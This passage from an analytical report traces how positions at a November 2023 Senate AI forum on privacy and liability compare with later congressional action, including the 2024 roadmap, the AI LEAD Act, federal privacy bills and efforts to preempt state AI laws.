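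Arnold wanted any federal AI legislation to include a savings clause preserving such lawsuits. Federal rules would set duties in advance, while state courts would compensate victims and adjust the standard of care as new kinds of harm appeared. Castro and Ingis could have accepted this without giving up their national privacy standard, since neither asked Congress to override tort law in general. But Castro's rule that deployers should pay, if Congress imposed it, would override tort law in any state whose courts also held developers liable.

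| Participant | State privacy statutes | State tort law |
|---|---|---|
| Castro | Override | No general position, but focus liability on deployers |
| Ingis | Override | No position, beyond a warning that liability could chill innovation |
| Shapiro | Override | Keep products liability law up to date and block frivolous suits |
| Lewis | Override many, by passing the ADPPA | Use existing law where it works, with federal guidelines for judges |
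| American Association for Justice | Keep | Keep |
| Arnold | No separate position | Keep, through a savings clause |

A savings clause might protect less than Arnold hoped. The Congressional Research Service describes *Geier v. American Honda*, a Supreme Court case about a car without a driver's side airbag. The federal car safety law had a savings clause for "liability under common law", but the Court blocked the lawsuit because it conflicted with federal regulators' deliberate decision to give carmakers a choice of safety restraints. Similarly, if a federal agency let AI developers choose between several safeguards, a victim might be unable to sue over one that a developer left out. Congress could try to prevent this by stating that the clause protects even lawsuits that conflict with federal rules, but companies would object that following the rules no longer protected them.

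A federal law that appears to replace only state regulations can also block some tort claims. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood*, a woman sued the railroad after a train killed her husband at a crossing. The federal law displaced state rules on any subject that federal regulations were "covering", and the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits blocked her claim that the train was going too fast. Her claim about inadequate warning devices survived. The ADPPA uses a very similar phrase, "covered by", so a federal privacy law with that wording would need a carefully written savings clause if Congress wanted to leave tort law unchanged.

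### Rules for the AI industry

Sitaraman (2023), the forum's one law professor, wrote about market power in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* and proposed no rule on tort liability. He divided the AI industry into four layers: hardware, mainly chips; the cloud computing services that store data and run models; the models, along with their data and the ways to access them; and the applications that the public uses. A few firms dominated the hardware layer and three dominated the cloud. Some companies worked in several layers, so they supplied their own competitors.

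Sitaraman proposed several remedies for cloud companies that compete with their own customers. For example, a cloud company that rents computers to a start-up with a legal chatbot could launch a rival chatbot, then raise the prices it charges the start-up, copy its features, or charge it heavily for moving its data elsewhere. Structural separation would stop the cloud company from owning the rival chatbot. A nondiscrimination rule would let it own the chatbot but require it to offer everyone the same published prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier for the start-up to switch to another cloud, much as people can keep their phone number when they change provider. Sitaraman also wanted a publicly run cloud, public data resources and many more AI specialists in government, so that the government would depend less on the largest companies. Congress had long used similar tools for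 energy, transportation, telecommunications and banking.

Most of these tools are meant to keep prices fair and markets open, but a competitive market can still produce dangerous products. Sitaraman's best argument linking concentration to harm is that when only one firm offers a model and the model is faulty, everyone who depends on it may make the same mistake. Licensing would address harm more directly. A regulator could require certain models to meet safety and effectiveness standards before they reach the market, and could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

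Surman was also worried about a few companies dominating AI, but thought a restrictive licensing system would make this worse because start-ups and open-source developers would struggle to get licenses and the largest companies would become gatekeepers. Sitaraman acknowledged tradeoffs and many possible designs. He had only certain models in mind, so a licensing requirement might not affect most small developers, but he did not say what the threshold should be.

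Lewis wanted a new expert agency for digital platforms, with authority over AI systems and algorithmic decisions. It would support audits, help researchers get data, keep best practices up to date, and advise other agencies on applying their existing powers to AI. According to Miller, Lewis spoke mostly about this agency during the discussion of liability. Lewis did not want special AI rules where older law already worked, such as copyright and civil rights law. He left open whether the agency could stop a company from releasing a product, which would probably be its most disputed power.

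Nkonde wanted companies to get permission before selling AI products. Nkonde's argument started from products liability law, under which consumers normally have to prove that a product was defective. They can hardly do this if they don't know that an AI system has used their data, so Nkonde wanted the government to look for problems before the product goes on sale, and used two existing bills as models. Under the approach of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, companies would assess a system's likely effects while still testing it. Specially trained civil servants would read the assessments, and companies would have to meet federal standards before entering the US market.

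Nkonde's other model was the ADPPA's data minimization rule. If apps collected less data, there would be less for companies like Fog Data Science to buy. Fog bought location data from people's phones and sold police a searchable database of where they had been.

Nkonde's proposal that developers should get permission from the creators of their training data has a weaker basis. It relied on a May 2023 Supreme Court ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a silkscreen of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. That case was a copyright dispute about a single image. It did not involve privacy or decide whether developers may train models on other people's work.

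Lipton warned against the "curse of generality". He argued that a law can't usefully tell people to "be good", and that a law telling AI companies to be safe and unbiased is not much better. He wanted rules for particular uses in particular industries. He thought liability, for example, should depend on how much control a person keeps. If a chatbot diagnosed and treated patients with no doctor involved, its developers and deployers should bear all the liability. If a doctor used the chatbot for suggestions but made the decision, it would be more like a web search.

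Lipton also thought that lawmakers could be specific about the wrong things. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many applications, partly by their number of parameters. Lipton expected that developers might soon get the same performance with a tenth as many. He was just as critical of requirements for "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because nobody had defined what it involved. Jain asked for red teaming, but his HIV example describes a particular attack that a developer can test for, which partly answers Lipton's objection. Lipton's warning about specific rules is not a strong argument against Lewis's agency either, since specialists could write separate rules for medical and hiring software more easily than Congress could.

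### Open-source models

The developer of an open-source model publishes components such as the model, its code or its training data for others to use and change. Surman argued that this makes it easier to find out what went wrong and who was responsible. It also lets people run a model on their own device without sending private data to a company. He also argued that openness encourages competition, citing Mozilla's own Firefox, an open-source web browser that gave people an alternative to the dominant one.

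Surman said open-source developers should meet minimum standards for responsible release, and he did not ask for an exemption for them. But he said the law should treat a small nonprofit differently from a large company that publishes models as part of its business strategy. He also warned that some companies call their models open when they are not. Jain did not discuss open source in his written statement, but he told Miller that it can support innovation and competition, and that closed models carry risks too. He thought the main question was what counts as responsible release.

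Surman gave the example of researchers who used open models to develop a way of testing the safety filters of popular closed chatbots, and in doing so found a possible way to attack them. Their work helps the chatbot companies fix their filters, but it could also help attackers. Surman told Miller that tying future security risks to open source was a "red herring", because more people looking for flaws makes software safer. This works well for a browser, whose users want the latest fix, but it does not address Arnold's concern about published model weights, because someone misusing an AI model has no reason to install a fix.

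## What Congress did with the proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor a general law on AI liability, although its members had drafted several of each. Some of the drafts closely resemble what participants asked for in November 2023. This resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because many of the ideas were older than the forum and their supporters also promoted them elsewhere. Showing that the forum influenced a bill would require evidence connecting the two, such as a sponsor who credits the forum, a participant who describes helping with the bill, or a drafting record that mentions the forum.

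### What the roadmap asked for

The four senators who ran the forums, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wrote the roadmap of May 2024 and said the forums had informed it. Its section on privacy and liability is only three paragraphs long. In the firmest, the group supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and said it should cover data minimization, data security, consumers' rights over their data, consent and disclosure, and data brokers. In another, it asked Senate committees to look for ways to reduce the amount of non-public personal information in AI systems, including incentives for research on privacy-protecting technology.

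The paragraph on liability is much weaker. The senators acknowledged that liability is difficult to assign because AI changes quickly and some products act more independently than others. They asked committees to consider "whether there is a need" for new standards, or for clearer versions of existing ones, and how to enforce them. The standards might apply to developers, deployers or end users. The senators didn't choose between negligence and strict liability or specify who should pay first, so Castro and Arnold could both have accepted the paragraph.

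The section also leaves open the questions that divided participants most. It does not settle whether a federal privacy law should override state laws or give people a private right of action. Nor does it mention the Section 230 that participants argued about; the roadmap's only "Section 230" is part of a defense act and concerns careers in digital engineering. The Working Group endorsed specific bills elsewhere in the roadmap, such as one to give researchers shared computing resources, but named none in this section. The roadmap does not mention the ADPPA, the failed privacy bill that Lewis, Surman and Robinson had supported.

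Other parts of the roadmap come close to what some participants wanted. The senators wrote that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply consistently to AI, much as Jain and Lewis had argued. They also asked committees to study the differences between open and closed models, which was Surman's subject. But the fourth forum also discussed how existing law applies to AI, so the roadmap's position on existing law can't be attributed to the sixth forum alone.

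Some of the vagueness was deliberate, because the Working Group wanted to complement the committees, which would write the bills. Schumer later called the committee chairs together and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* lists bias, deepfakes, workers and transparency among his priorities, but neither privacy nor liability. The omission suggests that neither was one of his top priorities, though a short press statement can't cover everything.

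Lewis's organization, Public Knowledge, welcomed the support for a privacy law and praised the forums for educating senators. It complained that the roadmap did too little to keep the AI market competitive and ignored fair use, the copyright rule that permits some unlicensed copying. It objected that the senators had no plan for lasting oversight of AI and repeated its call for an expert digital regulator. It did not criticize the liability paragraph, which fits Miller's report that Lewis had spent most of the liability discussion on the regulator.

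### Section 230

The main bill on Section 230 predated the forum. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 14 June 2023 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). The *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would have waived the immunity for claims and charges related to generative AI, as Arnold, Lewis and the American Association for Justice all wanted. The association's statement supported a Senate bill to rule out immunity for AI, presumably this one, so if either influenced the other, the bill influenced the forum.

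The sponsors said the bill would "clarify" the law, but its text used the word "waive". The difference matters a little because Arnold and Lewis thought Section 230 already didn't cover generative AI. A company could argue from the word "waive" that it did, since Congress has no need to waive an immunity that doesn't exist.

On 13 December 2023, five weeks after the forum, Senator Josh Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent (Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Washington Examiner, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023).

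A coalition had already written to Senate leaders warning that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the signers. The think tank TechFreedom organized the letter, and its free speech counsel was listed for that morning's forum on elections.

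Hawley had been promoting the bill since June, and no known statement of his connects his request with the forum, although Miller reported that Section 230 dominated the forum's discussion of liability. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2023) shows no progress beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No senator seems to have proposed Castro's amendment, which would have extended the immunity instead.

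### Bills on liability

The bill closest to Arnold's plan came almost two years after the forum. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal products liability law for AI.

| Subject | AI LEAD Act | Closest forum position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of AI | Every AI system is a product | Arnold |
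| Developers | Liable for carelessness in design or warnings, for broken warranties and, even if they took all possible care, for unreasonably dangerous defects | Arnold, though Arnold mostly kept strict liability for extreme harms |
| Deployers | Liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, or if the developer cannot pay | Lewis, in part; Castro wanted deployers to come first |
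| Contracts | No terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | Arnold on indemnification, and the American Association for Justice on arbitration |
| Lawsuits | Open to injured people, groups of them, and state and federal attorneys general | American Association for Justice |
| State law | Gives way only where it conflicts with the Act; states may protect people more strongly | Arnold and the American Association for Justice |

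The AI LEAD Act partly deals with Arnold's worry about unforeseeable harm by counting "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design. But someone who claims a design was careless would still have to prove that the risks were foreseeable and, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, that the developer could have used a safer one. That is hard to prove for a person who can't see inside the model. A strict liability claim may be easier, because it depends on whether the system was dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

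The bill is also hard on developers because complying with safety regulations would not rule out liability, though a court could take compliance into account. This leaves little room for the safe harbor that Shapiro's association offers to certified companies.

Deployers would do far better than under Castro's plan. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against a deployer that has neither modified nor misused the system. A clinic that used a diagnostic app as intended but ignored its obvious errors might owe nothing under the federal law, though the patient could perhaps still sue it for negligence under state law.

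Under the bill's rule for shared fault, each company may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. This wording is odd because joint and several liability normally means that each company owes the whole loss. In the earlier example, an insolvent app company was 30% at fault for a patient's $1,000,000 loss. A court could read the bill as requiring $600,000 from the model's developer and $100,000 from the clinic. The patient would then be $300,000 short.

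Another clause allows a deployer to be held liable in place of an insolvent developer. The app company probably counts as a developer because it wrote the app, so the clinic might owe the missing $300,000 as well as its own share. The patient would then recover everything, but the clinic would pay four times its share and could seek the extra only from an insolvent company. Congress would need to change this wording if it wanted Arnold's version of the rule.

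The bill leaves out several of Arnold's other ideas: a general duty to test models for dangerous abilities, a security standard for model weights and a special rule for attacks with biological or nuclear weapons.

The American Association for Justice endorsed the bill. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Lipsen, the association's chief executive, praised it for letting victims go before a judge and jury. The endorsement shows that a forum participant's organization supported the finished bill, but not that it helped write it. The committee's announcement suggests a more immediate cause, a hearing where Durbin previewed the bill and three parents described how AI chatbots had harmed their children. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill only as introduced.

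Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much larger draft of nearly 300 pages, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes liability rules almost identical to Durbin and Hawley's, including the exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs and the treatment of deployers who modify or misuse a system. The similarity suggests that Blackburn's staff worked from the earlier bill, so the rules need not have come from the forum.

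Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. This goes much further than denying immunity to generative AI, as some participants had wanted, because it would also expose ordinary websites to lawsuits over what their users post. The draft's savings clause preserves "generally applicable law", including common law, which is close to what Arnold wanted. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Barnes & Thornburg wrote about it that month.

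In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill is very close to Lipton's view of chatbots that only advise a doctor, and its exchange of protection for good conduct resembles Shapiro's and Kim's safe harbors. No public record seems to connect the bill with any of them, and it has not become law.

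In October 2026, three years after the forum discussed liability, members of Congress were still releasing first drafts on the subject. The latest, from a House Democrat, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Privacy bills

The privacy proposals came closer to becoming law in 2024. In April, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, her Republican counterpart in the House, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. Like the ADPPA, it combined data minimization with broad preemption of state privacy laws and a private right of action. The draft included most of what Lewis wanted and the national standard that Castro and Ingis wanted. But the version that McMorris Rodgers introduced in June no longer included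 the civil rights protections that Lewis wanted. Her committee canceled its vote later that month, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

Cantwell is the most likely personal link between the forum and a privacy bill, because she may have attended the session. But she had introduced her own comprehensive privacy bill in 2019, and the ADPPA already contained the main compromises, so the forum could at most have encouraged her to continue.

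Her committee, which would handle a Senate privacy bill, held a hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, Surman's organization, testified in favor of a federal privacy law. By then the House bill had stalled.

House Republicans made the next serious attempt in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. It gives the business side of the forum much of what it asked for. The bill would bar state rules that relate to its provisions and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*. Individuals could not sue. Regulators would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before acting, and this requirement would not expire. A company could therefore wait for a complaint before obeying some of the rules, which illustrates why the American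 Association for Justice wanted private lawsuits.

Eric Null, who has worked on privacy at Jain's organization, the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the draft "a major step back" from earlier bills. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) argued that the draft would not protect people's privacy without significant improvements. He had a point about enforcement at least, since both the ADPPA and the 2024 bill would have let people sue.

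A House subcommittee examined the bill on 3 June 2026. Caitriona Fitzgerald testified for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). The other witnesses came from a software trade group, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce and a law firm (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). None of them had taken part in the forum. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August, and no later vote is known. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

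Narrower privacy rules may have a better chance of passing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (22 June 2026) reported that senior House members had agreed on changes to a children's online safety bill, including provisions on privacy and data brokers. Jain had wanted a national registry of data brokers, and Evans had wanted companies to stop giving young people tools made for adults. But children's safety was already a popular cause in Congress, so the overlap is not evidence that either of them influenced the bill.

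### Attempts to override state AI laws

Castro, Ingis and Shapiro had asked Congress to replace state privacy laws with a federal one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. Lipsen argued publicly that the House bill would block consumer protections. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn that removed the moratorium from its version of the bill. No participant had asked for such a moratorium in the statements described here, so the Senate was not rejecting what the business participants had proposed in 2023.

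In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override those laws by itself. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft included some federal policy. It would write existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

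Senators negotiated a stricter deal that summer. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that they were considering a bill to make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Under the terms described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, but the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. They had not published the bill's text.

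The power to block a model resembles Nkonde's system of permission before sale and the licensing Sitaraman described, and the duty of care is close to the duties Arnold proposed for developers. None of the three negotiators belonged to the Working Group. Stan relies on anonymous aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, and does not mention the forum. The AI incidents of summer 2026 are a more likely reason for the talks than written statements from 2023.

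Two organizations from the forum did try to change the bill. Public Knowledge and Common Sense Media signed a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signers asked for binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Public Knowledge had earlier supported the ADPPA, which would have given states much less freedom. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns privacy and the other the safety of advanced AI, but they show that a group's view of preemption can depend heavily on what Congress offers in exchange.

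By the end of September the talks had stopped. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The parties do not seem to have reached an agreement by early December.

### The Take It Down Act

Castro had asked for laws against sharing faked intimate images, and Congress did pass a law on that subject. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

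Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, a month after the Working Group had supported considering legislation on the subject. The timing makes some influence possible, but the roadmap does not credit the idea to Castro or the sixth forum, and it places the idea in the section on high-impact uses of AI instead of the one on privacy. No known public statement connects the Act with the forum. Other senators were working on the same problem. Durbin's DEFIANCE Act, aimed at those responsible for sexually explicit deepfakes, passed the Senate in July 2024, but he and his colleagues had to reintroduce it the following year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.
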